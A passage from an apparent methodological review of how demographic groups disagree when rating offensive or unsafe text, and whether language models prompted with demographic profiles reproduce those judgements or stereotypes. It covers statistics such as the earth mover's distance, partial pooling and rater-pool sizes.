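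They conclude that demographic information captures a real pattern, but that residual variation hides it in individuals. They measured how much of the disagreement about the same item each demographic attribute explained. No single attribute explained more than 6.2 percent in D3CODE, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN or 1.7 percent in DICES. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63 and 71 percent.

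These figures are small, but they are compatible with sizeable gaps between groups. With two equal groups and an evenly divided item, the share of variance that membership explains is the square of the gap, so a gap of 10 percentage points explains 1 percent. An explained share of 6.2 percent corresponds to a gap of about 25 points, such as 62.5 against 37.5 percent. The difference in agreement is also the square of the gap, so 3.1 points corresponds to a gap of about 18. The comparison is rough, because the attributes in D3CODE have as many as 21 categories and most items don't divide raters evenly. But a developer would want to know about a gap of 25 points, even though guessing individual answers from group membership would still be wrong 37.5 percent of the time.

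### Did the models know what groups think?

The σ²/n argument explains why a real improvement is easier to detect in averages, but it doesn't explain why the gain from adding profiles to the prompted models was larger for the population (0.059) than for groups (0.033). On a given set of ratings, the residual adds the same expected error to every version of a model, so it cancels when we subtract one version's error from another's. If the models had mainly learned how groups differ, we would expect a smaller gain for the population than for groups, because the deviations of different groups partly cancel in an average over everyone.

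Part of the gain may come from averaging yes-or-no answers. Suppose 30 percent of raters call a comment offensive. A model given only the text gets the same input for every rater, so it may answer no each time, for a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. A model that answers yes for a random fifth of the profiles has an error of about (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01, even though its answers are unrelated to group. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by shuffling the profiles among the raters, but they report no such test.

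Estimating the population's view directly also worked better than averaging predictions for individual profiles. When text-only models estimated what share of people would find each item offensive, the error was 0.065 for prompted models and 0.045 for trained ones. The corresponding errors from averaging were 0.128 and 0.075, even when the models reasoned about the profiles.

Profiles did improve the direct estimates, to 0.050 and 0.037 with reasoning, even though the share of a broad pool who find a comment offensive doesn't depend on which rater's profile the model is given. Wang and colleagues explain the improvement partly by saying that profiles reduce the models' tendency to assume too much consensus. Without profiles, the models estimated that 37.1 percent of the items would each offend fewer than one person in ten. With profiles and reasoning, that fell to 25.6 percent, against 16.8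 percent in the actual ratings. The improvement was also greatest on the items that divided raters most evenly. Profiles seem to help by making a model allow for differences between people, which doesn't require information about how any group differs.

Averaging probably helped here as well. With profiles, a model estimated the same share separately for each rater, and Wang and colleagues averaged these estimates. Before averaging, prompted models improved only from 0.067 to 0.059, which was not statistically significant.

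Wang and colleagues also tested more directly for knowledge of groups. Models that reasoned about profiles recovered some broad tendencies, such as which groups call more items offensive overall. Reactions to particular items were much harder to predict. Raters in Japan, for instance, called fewer comments offensive than average, but a comment on a sensitive part of Japanese history might offend them more than it offends other raters. Only the prompted models with reasoning predicted the direction of such exceptions significantly better than chance, and they beat chance by less than four percentage points.

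In another test, on POPQUORN, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction of how a rater would differ from the pool with one taken from a random item. This improved the predictions of individual ratings in three of four comparisons, so the original predicted deviations evidently helped little.

None of this invalidates the decomposition, and the data do contain group differences. But the models' improvement at higher levels is mostly not evidence that they had learned those differences.

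### Studies that find more

*P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) gives demographics a larger role. In the study, 543 people in the United Kingdom and the United States labeled comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit with ten social dimensions, such as support, conflict or fun, producing 28,775 annotations. The paper reports that demographics and personality "significantly predict" the labels. Men assigned an average of 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70, and they also differed in which labels they chose (χ²(10) = 143.33, p < 0.001).

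The effect behind that statistic is tiny. Men and women together assigned about 50,000 labels, so the association between gender and choice of label is about 0.05 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The test also treats every label as independent, although each person rated about 50 comments. Cercas Curry and colleagues call the demographic effects modest and find that the platform a comment came from mattered most. Their results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a large sample can make a very small difference highly statistically significant.

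In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin argue that earlier prediction studies failed because they examined one attribute at a time, and that fine-grained combinations of education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality reveal much more. On hate speech, their model scored 0.725 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while a model given only the text scored 0.415.

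Most of that gain depends on how the models were compared. The text-only model was trained on majority votes and then scored on individual ratings, so its training data left out the disagreement it had to predict. The result also depends on the program that turns text into numbers. With two others, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model scored about 0.70 and demographics added only about 0.01. On a toxicity dataset, the gain with those two programs was larger, at 0.03 to 0.04.

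Nearly every rater in the hate speech test had also supplied training data. A combination of six or more attributes may single out one person, and Orlikowski and colleagues had already found that models use rare profiles to identify individual raters. Zhang and Çöltekin also found that raters with the same level of education were close together in the model's internal representation about 2.6 times as often as expected by chance. But the model builds that representation from the raters' attributes, so people who share an attribute would probably be closer together even if the attribute had nothing to do with their ratings.

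Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, try to explain why studies disagree. They split a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 random ways, always testing on comments and raters that were not in the training data. Demographics helped most when raters mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. They argue that agreement in training makes group patterns easier to learn, while disagreement in testing leaves more for the rater's background to explain. Demographics also helped more when there was more training data and when the test raters' demographic profiles had appeared in training. Together, the four conditions accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in how much demographics helped.

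They also ran the control that Wang and colleagues did not report. The figures below are the percent chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful rating above a randomly chosen non-hateful one, so guessing would score 50.

| Division of the data | Model | Text only | Shuffled demographics | Real demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Simple | 64.73 | 64.54 | 66.01 |
| Favourable | Stronger | 78.03 | 77.93 | 78.21 |
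| Ordinary | Simple | 92.26 | 91.91 | 92.25 |
| Ordinary | Stronger | 90.41 | 90.09 | 90.40 |

The model did better with real demographics than with shuffled ones, so it had learned something about groups that carried over to new people. But the gain was at most 1.28 points, and it almost vanished with a better model on the same comments. In a larger comparison, demographics added at most 0.60 points for new raters among the models that Cai and Zafarani trained on the task. For models given only instructions, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.24 points to a gain of 1.78. On POPQUORN, demographics added up to 7.53 points to a trained model, but Cai and Zafarani tested it on new comments rated by the same 262 people, so some of the gain may again come from recognising individuals.

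Their most direct test used pairs of raters who had given opposite answers to the same comment. The model was right if it gave the higher probability of "hateful" to the rater who had called the comment hateful. It again did better with real demographics than with shuffled ones. But even knowing the exact group rates would allow only limited accuracy on this test. In the 55/45 example, always picking the member of A would be right for 60 percent of the disagreeing pairs with one rater from each group.

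Group effects may be larger for particular kinds of text. Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' in POPQUORN, and their D3CODE results suggest that women may react more strongly to slurs about prostitution. Averaging over many items would dilute such effects. These effects are also easy to misidentify. When Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the D3CODE raters into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Only attachment to care, a moral value rather than a demographic category, had a clear effect of its own in both halves. In a hate speech dataset, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings, but by coincidence they had received more of those comments and had mostly rated them as not hateful. Publishing that as a finding about Hindus would have created a stereotype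 based on which comments they happened to rate.

### What would settle the disagreement

The studies disagree mainly about how much a profile reveals about someone the model has never seen. To find out, researchers should test models on new people, compare real profiles with shuffled ones, and use a strong text-only model trained on individual ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin could do all three with their existing data. If fine combinations of attributes still produced a large gain, they would be right that earlier studies looked at too few attributes at once. If the gain appeared only for people already in the training data, the model would mostly be recognising individuals.

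Measuring the group differences themselves requires new ratings. Ideally, several hundred people per group would all rate the same items, which would rule out coincidences like the one with the Hindu raters. They should also rate some items twice, so that researchers can tell stable personal views from inconsistency. *Two Emojis of Difference* uses a decision study, which estimates from a first round of ratings how much reliability would improve with more raters or more items. An evaluator could use this method to decide which to pay for.

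To test for item-specific effects, researchers need to state their predictions in advance, such as that women will rate slurs against women as more offensive than men do, and include ordinary texts for comparison. If they search thousands of combinations of group and text afterwards, some will look convincing by chance.

Groups defined by several attributes at once will remain hard to study one item at a time. Four attributes with four categories each make 256 groups, and recruiting 400 raters for each group would take 102,400 people. Researchers will have to pool evidence across items and groups, which means assuming that a group's reaction to one text helps predict its reaction to similar texts. They can test that assumption by predicting the group's average reaction to texts they left out of the analysis.

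## What a group average hides

A group average can be accurate and still mislead readers about the group. The group's members may be sharply divided, errors about individuals may cancel out, or the average may come from only three or four raters. Evaluators can address much of this with better reporting and statistics, but sometimes they need more raters.

### Two groups with the same mean

Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that criticised male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. The scale ran from A, not offensive at all, to E, very offensive. The men answered B, B, C and C, and the women answered A, A, C and E. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, use these ratings to show what a mean leaves out. If the five answers count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both groups have the same mean:

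Men: (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375

Women: (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.375

Two of the women found nothing offensive in the comment, and one found it very offensive. A developer who saw only the means would conclude that men and women both find it mildly offensive, which is a fair description of the men but not of the women.

To compare whole distributions, Occhipinti and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. Imagine each group's ratings as piles of earth along the scale. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by the number of steps it travels. On a five-point scale,

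EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

where P₁ is the share of one group's ratings at the lowest point, P₂ the share at the lowest two points, and so on, and the Qs are the same shares for the other group.

| | A | A or B | A to C | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to 1.0. One can get the same answer by moving the men's two Bs down one step to A and one of their Cs up two steps to E. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so the similarity between the groups is 1 − 1.0/4 = 0.75, where 1 means identical distributions.

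The earth mover's distance shows that two groups differ but not whether either is divided. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) measures division by how far a group's ratings depart from a single peak. The score is the largest rise from one answer to the next, moving outwards from the most common answer, divided by the height of the main peak. The men's ratings never rise, so they score 0. Half of the women chose A, none chose B and a quarter chose C, so they score 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

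Eight ratings illustrate the arithmetic, but they are very weak evidence that men and women disagree about this comment. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight raters into two groups of four, 46 give a distance of at least 1.0.

### Errors that cancel

Averages can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where the model gets the overall split exactly right but both groups badly wrong.

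| | Humans who prefer the option | Model's prediction | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For group A it is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. The overall share is a weighted sum of the groups' shares, so many different pairs of group shares produce the same overall share, just as many different populations fit Robinson's state totals. Wu and Bodhwani present the reversal as a mathematical possibility, not as something they observed in a model.

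Reporting each group separately exposes this error, but every group contains smaller groups whose differences can cancel out in the same way. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 252 people's safety ratings of the DICES conversations. They estimated that white and South Asian women reported more safety risks than men of the same background, while East Asian women reported fewer. An average for all women mixes these opposite tendencies. The evidence for these tendencies is modest, because only 24 raters were in the East Asian category and allowing race to interact with gender, age and education improved the model's predictions only slightly.

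Averaging over several texts can also hide disagreement. Suppose men find only the first of two comments toxic and women find only the second toxic. Both groups have called half the comments toxic, even though they disagree about both. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos simulated a similar case and concluded that researchers should never pool ratings across comments. That rule is too strict for measuring only how often a group objects, but it is good advice for measuring disagreement. Their method measures how divided raters are on each comment and then averages the results.

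Evaluators also have to choose how to combine a model's errors across groups. Suppose a model's error is 0.05 for a group of 900 raters and 0.35 for a group of 100. Averaging over raters gives 0.08, averaging over groups gives 0.20, and reporting the worst group gives 0.35. Wu and Bodhwani argue that the choice should depend on what the evaluator claims to measure. An evaluator who claims that the model works for both groups shouldn't rely on the 0.08.

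A model can have a low error for a group and still miss an opinion that some members hold. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a group splits 70, 20 and 10 percent among three answers, and the model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model has left out the view of one member in ten.

### How many people share a profile?

Dividing raters into smaller groups prevents some of this cancelling, but it quickly leaves too few people in each group. Occhipinti and colleagues used three tasks from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled for *Beyond Demographics*. They kept two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education, which make 144 possible profiles. The average text has 6.02 ratings, so even if every rater of a text had a different profile, about 138 profiles would have no rater.

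Occhipinti and colleagues therefore combined no more than two attributes at a time. Even so, sorting each of their 43,402 ratings in ten ways produced about 268,000 pairings of a text with a group. That is an average of roughly 1.6 ratings per pairing, so many of these "group distributions" must be one person's answer.

Newer datasets have this problem too. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a benchmark for six Asia-Pacific countries. Its prompts combine a short question with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. A clock is physically harmless, but giving one is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Three local raters judge each response for safety and, separately, for cultural appropriateness. The table gives the size of the rater pool in five of the countries.

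| Country | Raters |
|---|---|
| India | 12, with four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English |
| South Korea | 9 for English prompts and 9 for Korean |
| Singapore | 9 for Malay and 6 for Tamil |
| Pakistan | 3 |
| Bangladesh | 3 |

The rater pools were also less varied than the countries. All eight raters for Tamil and Hindi in India were Hindu. All nine raters for Korean prompts were co-authors of the paper, and eight were graduate students. Singapore's two groups included no Chinese Singaporeans, the country's largest ethnic group. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge these limits and write that a single label for a country cannot represent the full range of judgements in it.

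The next table shows how much we can learn from a cell about one yes-or-no question if we generously assume that its raters are a random sample of the group.

| Raters in the cell | 95% interval if half say yes | Chance of missing a view held by one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7–93% | 66% |
| 20 | 27–73% | 12% |
| 100 | 40–60% | Almost zero |
| 400 | 45–55% | Almost zero |

If all four raters say yes, the interval still runs from 40 to 100 percent. Four Tamil speakers are therefore too few to show what most Tamil speakers think, or whether Tamil speakers disagree with Hindi speakers by ten percentage points. Agreement among the raters doesn't solve this. Bangladesh's three volunteers agreed almost perfectly, but people recruited through one research partner may have a lot in common.

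Four raters can still show that a view exists. If one of them explains that a response insults a religious custom, the developer learns of an objection. Overton pluralism, the aim of covering the range of views people hold, would require a model to take that objection into account. The Pluralis raters also contribute some local knowledge. One well-informed person can tell a developer that importing e-cigarettes is illegal in Singapore, and 400 raters would add little. The small pools become a problem when a company treats the majority vote of three people as a country's opinion.

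### Publishing the distribution

The simplest remedy is to publish how many people gave each answer, with an interval around any percentage. For a share p among n independent raters, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This works well for 400 raters but fails badly in small cells. If four out of four raters say yes, it gives 100 percent with no uncertainty. An exact interval, which includes every true share that could plausibly have produced the observed count, gives the 40 to 100 percent mentioned above.

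One DICES conversation shows why the counts matter. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded with encouragement. Homan and colleagues report that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters. With so few raters, the intervals are wide, roughly 49 to 84 percent and 20 to 55 percent, and the 34-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 60. The groups probably do differ here, and Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains it. But they chose the conversation as an illustration from a large set, which makes an exaggerated gap more likely. Women and men differed by only six points, which could easily be chance. Reporting only the gap between Black and white raters would also leave out the 30 percent of Black raters who did not call the conversation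 unsafe.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that measurements of how divided raters were over a comment became only slightly more reliable beyond 20 raters. Their evidence comes from DICES, the only collection they knew of with so many raters per item. But their finding concerns patterns across a whole dataset. As the table shows, 20 raters leave a group's share on a single item very uncertain, and the 20 may have to be split among several groups.

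Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers also state which population they are studying and how they found the raters and collected the judgements. They suggest repeating the analysis with other reasonable ways of grouping or weighting people, because a result that depends on where one age band ends is fragile. They also want researchers to look at the questions on which groups agree. This is a good safeguard against stereotyping because those questions make it easy to spot a model that produces differences where people have none.

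### Partial pooling

Publishing intervals shows the uncertainty without reducing it. Partial pooling reduces it by using other groups' ratings. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes partial pooling as a compromise between assuming that every group has the same average and estimating each group from its own data alone. A multilevel model treats the groups' true averages as varying around a common value, estimates how much they vary, and pulls each group's estimate towards that value, most strongly for the groups with the least data.

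Suppose that half of all raters call a reply offensive, but three of the four raters in a small group do. A simple version of the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much groups really differ. Suppose their true shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a variance of τ² = 0.1² = 0.01.
2. Calculate the noise in the small group's figure. A yes-or-no answer has a variance of about σ² = 0.25 when opinion is fairly evenly divided, so an average of four has a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625.
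3. Find the weight for the group's own data: w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0625) = 0.138.
4. Combine the group's figure with the overall figure: 0.138 × 0.75 + 0.862 × 0.50 = 0.53.

The estimate falls from 75 percent to 53 percent. With more raters, the same 75 percent would survive much better:

| Raters saying yes | Weight on the group's own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.14 | 53% |
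| 18 of 24 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 300 of 400 | 0.94 | 74% |

Health researchers use this approach for combinations of sex, race, education, income and age. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 such combinations, some with fewer than ten members. Pooling narrowed the range of the averages from 23.5–53.8 to 34.2–48.1. Most of the extreme raw averages presumably came from combinations with few members.

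Simulations suggest that pooling usually brings the estimates closer to the truth. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several methods on 192 simulated intersections. With 50,000 people, or about 260 per intersection, nearly all the methods were accurate. In much smaller samples, separate averages for each intersection were poor estimates and the multilevel method did best. But Evans and colleagues caution that pooling does not entirely avoid the problem of small cells.

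### Does pooling erase small groups?

Pooling can hide a real difference between a small group and everyone else. Suppose all four members of the group call the reply offensive because it repeats an insult that only people like them hear. Under the assumptions above, the model estimates the group's share at 57 percent. Readers will conclude that the group is much like everyone else, largely because the evaluator recruited only four of its members. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous raters, who seemed particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. Under the same assumptions, these raters' answers would get a weight of only 0.29 in the estimate for their group.

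Defenders of pooling can reply that the raw figure is misleading too. Gelman and colleagues point out that noisy estimates tend to be too large and may have the wrong sign. If an evaluator tests 144 profiles that don't differ from the rest, about seven will look significantly different by chance. Publishing those seven results would create stereotypes about people based on sampling error. Merging small categories, the usual alternative to pooling, erases differences more completely than pooling does. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, a study of British health data, merged sparse categories into broader ones, such as Indian into Asian, to keep at least ten people in each cell.

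Evaluators can also choose what to pool towards. Gelman and colleagues explain that a model with information about the groups pulls each estimate towards a prediction for similar groups instead of the overall average. If few raters are older Black women, for example, the model can use the ratings of other Black women and other older people, and their reactions to similar texts. If the resulting prediction is 65 percent, three yes answers out of four would give an estimate of 66 percent, not 53.

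This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't solve the problem of an insult that only one group recognises. If nothing else in the data predicts the group's reaction, the model will treat most of it as noise. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw count beside the pooled estimate, and describe a small pooled difference as a sign of too little evidence, not as proof that the groups agree. If all four members of a group object, that is also a good reason to recruit more members.

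### Sending human raters where models do worst

Perspective-Driven Inference is a method for deciding whom to recruit. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, developed it for researchers who can afford a language model's rating of every text but only a limited number of human ratings. It works as follows:

1. A language model rates all the texts.
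2. Researchers collect a first batch of human ratings at random.
3. A second model learns to predict, from a rater's demographics, how far the language model's rating will be from the human one.
4. Researchers choose the next batch so that people with large predicted errors are more likely to be included, while everyone keeps some chance. They update the predictions after each batch until the budget runs out.
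5. For each group, they correct the language model's average using the differences between its ratings and the human ones.

In its simplest form, the corrected average for a group with N possible ratings is

θ = (1/N) × Σ [ m_i + (s_i/π_i) × (h_i − m_i) ]

Here m_i is the language model's rating, h_i is the human rating, s_i is 1 if researchers collected the human rating and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability of collecting it. Dividing by π_i corrects for the uneven sampling. A human rating with a one-in-five chance of being collected counts five times, because it also represents four similar uncollected ratings.

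Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, with GPT-5.2 as the language model and 200 human ratings per trial. Of the age groups, the model predicted raters aged 50 and over worst. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 20 trials.

| Task and raters | Human ratings chosen at random | Human ratings directed by predicted error |
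|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50 and over | 13.63 | 11.23 |
| Politeness, average of age groups | 6.35 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 and over | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Offensiveness, average of age groups | 3.86 | 6.04 |

Directing the ratings slightly reduced the error for older raters but raised the average error across age groups. For offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.38 to 7.31. Most of the benefit came from having human ratings at all. Without them, GPT-5.2's error for older raters' offensiveness judgements was over 24 points with every prompt tested.

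The method doesn't guarantee more ratings from minorities either. In the offensiveness task, the average number of ratings from Black raters fell from 9.0 to 6.8. The model that predicts errors also can't distinguish a group that the language model gets wrong from one whose members simply disagree, so it may spend the budget on the group that disagrees. And Mehrotra and colleagues estimated averages for gender, age and education separately, so their method doesn't solve the problem of combined profiles.

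An evaluator mainly worried about one badly predicted group might accept these drawbacks. If the group is known in advance, recruiting a fixed number of its members would be simpler. In either case, people in that group do the extra work, and Mehrotra and colleagues recommend telling them so and paying them accordingly. They also warn that a finding about raters over 50 does not establish how any particular older person thinks.

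### Writing up the 55/45 result

Suppose an evaluator has found the 55/45 split with 400 raters in each group. A good results statement might read:

> We asked 400 adults in group A and 400 in group B, all from a US online panel, whether a chatbot's joke about religion was offensive. In group A, 220 said yes (55 percent, 95 percent interval 50 to 60) and 180 said no. In group B, 180 said yes (45 percent, interval 40 to 50) and 220 said no. The gap was 10 percentage points (interval 3 to 17). The intervals allow for chance but not for differences between panel members and other adults. We did not ask for reasons, and the result does not show how any particular member of either group would answer.

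A careless version would be "Group A is more sensitive to offensive content than group B (p < 0.01)." The p-value is correct, but the sentence presents a percentage as a trait and generalizes from 400 panel members to a whole group. Evans and colleagues warn that publishing differences between social groups without discussing their causes may encourage readers to see the differences as biological. Readers of the longer statement at least learn that the cause is unknown.

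The evaluator's wording should also depend on the sample size. If 14 of 25 raters in A and 11 of 25 in B had said yes, the gap would be slightly larger, at 12 points, but its interval would run from 16 points higher in B to 40 points higher in A. The evaluator should then write that the study was too small to tell which group objected more.

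## Whether models told a person's group reproduce judgements or stereotypes

Few evaluators can pay for 400 raters from every group, so some use a language model instead. A model can rate thousands of texts cheaply, and it spares people from reading abuse for hours. Evaluators prompt the model in two ways. In demographic conditioning, they give the model a profile, such as "you are a Black woman", and ask it to judge a text as a person with that profile would. In perspective-taking, they ask how a group would judge the text, for example what percentage of Black women would find it offensive.

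A faithful response to a profile would move the model's rating by as much as the group really differs from everyone else:

m_g − m ≈ h_g − h

Here m is the model's rating without a profile, and m_g is its rating with the profile of group g. The human averages are h for all raters and h_g for the group. In the 55/45 example, half of all raters call the reply offensive, so telling the model that a rater belongs to A should raise its probability of "offensive" from 50 to 55 percent. If the probability rises to 90 percent instead, the change is in the right direction, but the model is predicting that nearly everyone in A finds the reply offensive, when only 55 percent do.

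### Profiles and ratings in 23 models

Occhipinti and colleagues made this comparison with 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. Eleven of the models came in two versions: a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow instructions. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate Twitter posts were, on five-point scales. The human ratings came from 971 people.

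Each prompt ended so that the model's next output had to be one of five letters, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter. They used the earth mover's distance to compare this distribution of answers with the group's.

On the comment about male politicians described earlier, the largest Llama model produced a gender gap that the raters didn't have. Men and women both averaged 0.375, but the model's average was about 0.36 with a man's profile and 0.05 with a woman's. The model also missed most of the disagreement among the women. With a woman's profile, it put 84 percent of the probability on "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women chose, and almost none on "very offensive", which one of them chose.

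One comment proves little, but the averages over all the offensiveness ratings also show a gender gap that the raters didn't have.

| Profile | How far the group's ratings differ from the average | Shift in tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
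| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.011 |
| Black man | +0.061 | +0.063 | −0.011 |

Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, and the profile of Black people raised tuned models' offensiveness ratings too, but by about 50% too much. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile of women raised tuned models' ratings by 0.039. That error matches the old stereotype that women are easily offended. Occhipinti and colleagues write that tuned models gave higher offensiveness ratings whichever group the profile named, but in their figures the profiles of White people and men lowered the ratings.

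Some of each shift comes from adding any profile at all, and subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes that part. Black raters' offensiveness ratings were 0.070 higher than White raters'. The gap between the two profiles was 0.075 in base models and 0.106 in tuned models. On politeness, Black raters' ratings were 0.029 higher than White raters', but tuned models' ratings were 0.048 lower with a Black profile than with a White one. The models seem to have picked up some real differences and some false ones, and an evaluator without human ratings couldn't tell which were which.

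### Did the profiles bring models closer to the groups?

Occhipinti and colleagues also measured whether a profile made a model's distribution of ratings more similar to the group's. Averaged over the three tasks, profiles made tuned models better at matching White raters and men but worse at matching Black raters, Asian raters and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. On a five-point scale, a loss of 0.074 is like moving another 30 percent of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

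A profile can make a model less similar to a group without producing a stereotype, because similarity also depends on where the model started. Suppose all raters average 0.30 on a comment, Black raters average 0.35 and the model, without a profile, gives it 0.40. A faithful profile would raise the model's rating by the same 0.05 gap, to 0.45, and double its distance from Black raters. Something like this probably happened here, since the profile of a Black man moved tuned models by almost exactly the right amount and similarity on offensiveness still fell. The result for women is better evidence of stereotyping, because a faithful profile would hardly have moved the models.

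The base models' good results should be read with the same caution. Profiles brought the ratings of 10 of the 11 base models closer to those of the groups named, and on average the match improved for every group. But the base models had overrated offensiveness, and most profiles lowered their ratings. Without profiles, their politeness ratings averaged 0.38, against a human mean of 0.58, and profiles raised them. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group differed, so much of the improvement came from correcting a general error.

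Larger models matched human ratings better overall but were no better at adjusting to a profile. The correlation between a model's size and the benefit it got from profiles was 0.016. Instruction tuning is a likely source of the exaggeration, because each base model shares its original training with the tuned version it was compared with. The comparison can't show which part of the tuning is responsible.

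The effect of profiles also depends on their wording. In a second version of the test, an interviewer asked the model to introduce itself, and the prompt included a reply stating the profile in the first person. Profiles worded this way made tuned models worse for all sixteen groups tested, including White people and men. Profiles therefore worsened results for minority groups under both wordings but improved them for majority groups only under the first.

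### Whose judgements do models match by default?

Evaluators often leave the profile out and treat the model's answer as that of an average person. When Occhipinti and colleagues tested models without profiles and pooled the three tasks, every tuned model was closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. This may be because there were more White raters, which makes their distributions smoother and easier to match. The gaps shrank when the researchers kept only one rating per group for each text, but every tuned model was still closest to White raters.

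Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had found much the same with nine older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings. Adding a group to the question had mixed results. It helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' offensiveness scores, made no difference to GPT-4, and made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness scores. Some models also refused more often to answer when the prompt named certain groups, such as Black people.

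Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found no consistent preference for any group. They collected about 75,000 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets, without giving the models any profile. The models agreed more often with white raters on POPQUORN, but more often with raters who were not white on a separate toxicity dataset. At most, a model was about 5 percent more likely to agree with one group than with another. Sun and colleagues used only POPQUORN, which also supplied two of the three tasks in the study of 23 models, so the greater agreement with white raters may partly reflect who rated POPQUORN.

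In the same study, how much the human raters disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would agree with a given rater far better than the rater's demographics did. This is partly arithmetic, because a model's answer can match only half the raters when they split evenly between yes and no, but can match all of them when they agree. Disagreement among raters would therefore predict agreement with the model even if demographic groups differed sharply in their judgements.

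Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. That is reasonable for a researcher who needs one label per text and is not studying a particular group. It is less reassuring for a researcher who is, because the study compared only white with non-white raters. If Black and Asian raters differ from white raters in opposite directions, combining them hides both differences.

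### Written answers in a group's voice

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked for written answers, which give a model more room than ratings do to elaborate on an identity. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers put the same questions to 2023 versions of four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B), telling them to speak from the perspective of, for example, a woman living in America.

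The researchers tested whether a model's answers were closer to what members of a group wrote or to what outsiders wrote when imitating them. They suspected the answers would be closer to the imitations, because online text seldom records who wrote it, and much of the text that explicitly mentions a group comes from people outside it. They compared four models on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons for each group. When asked what life is like for the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people.

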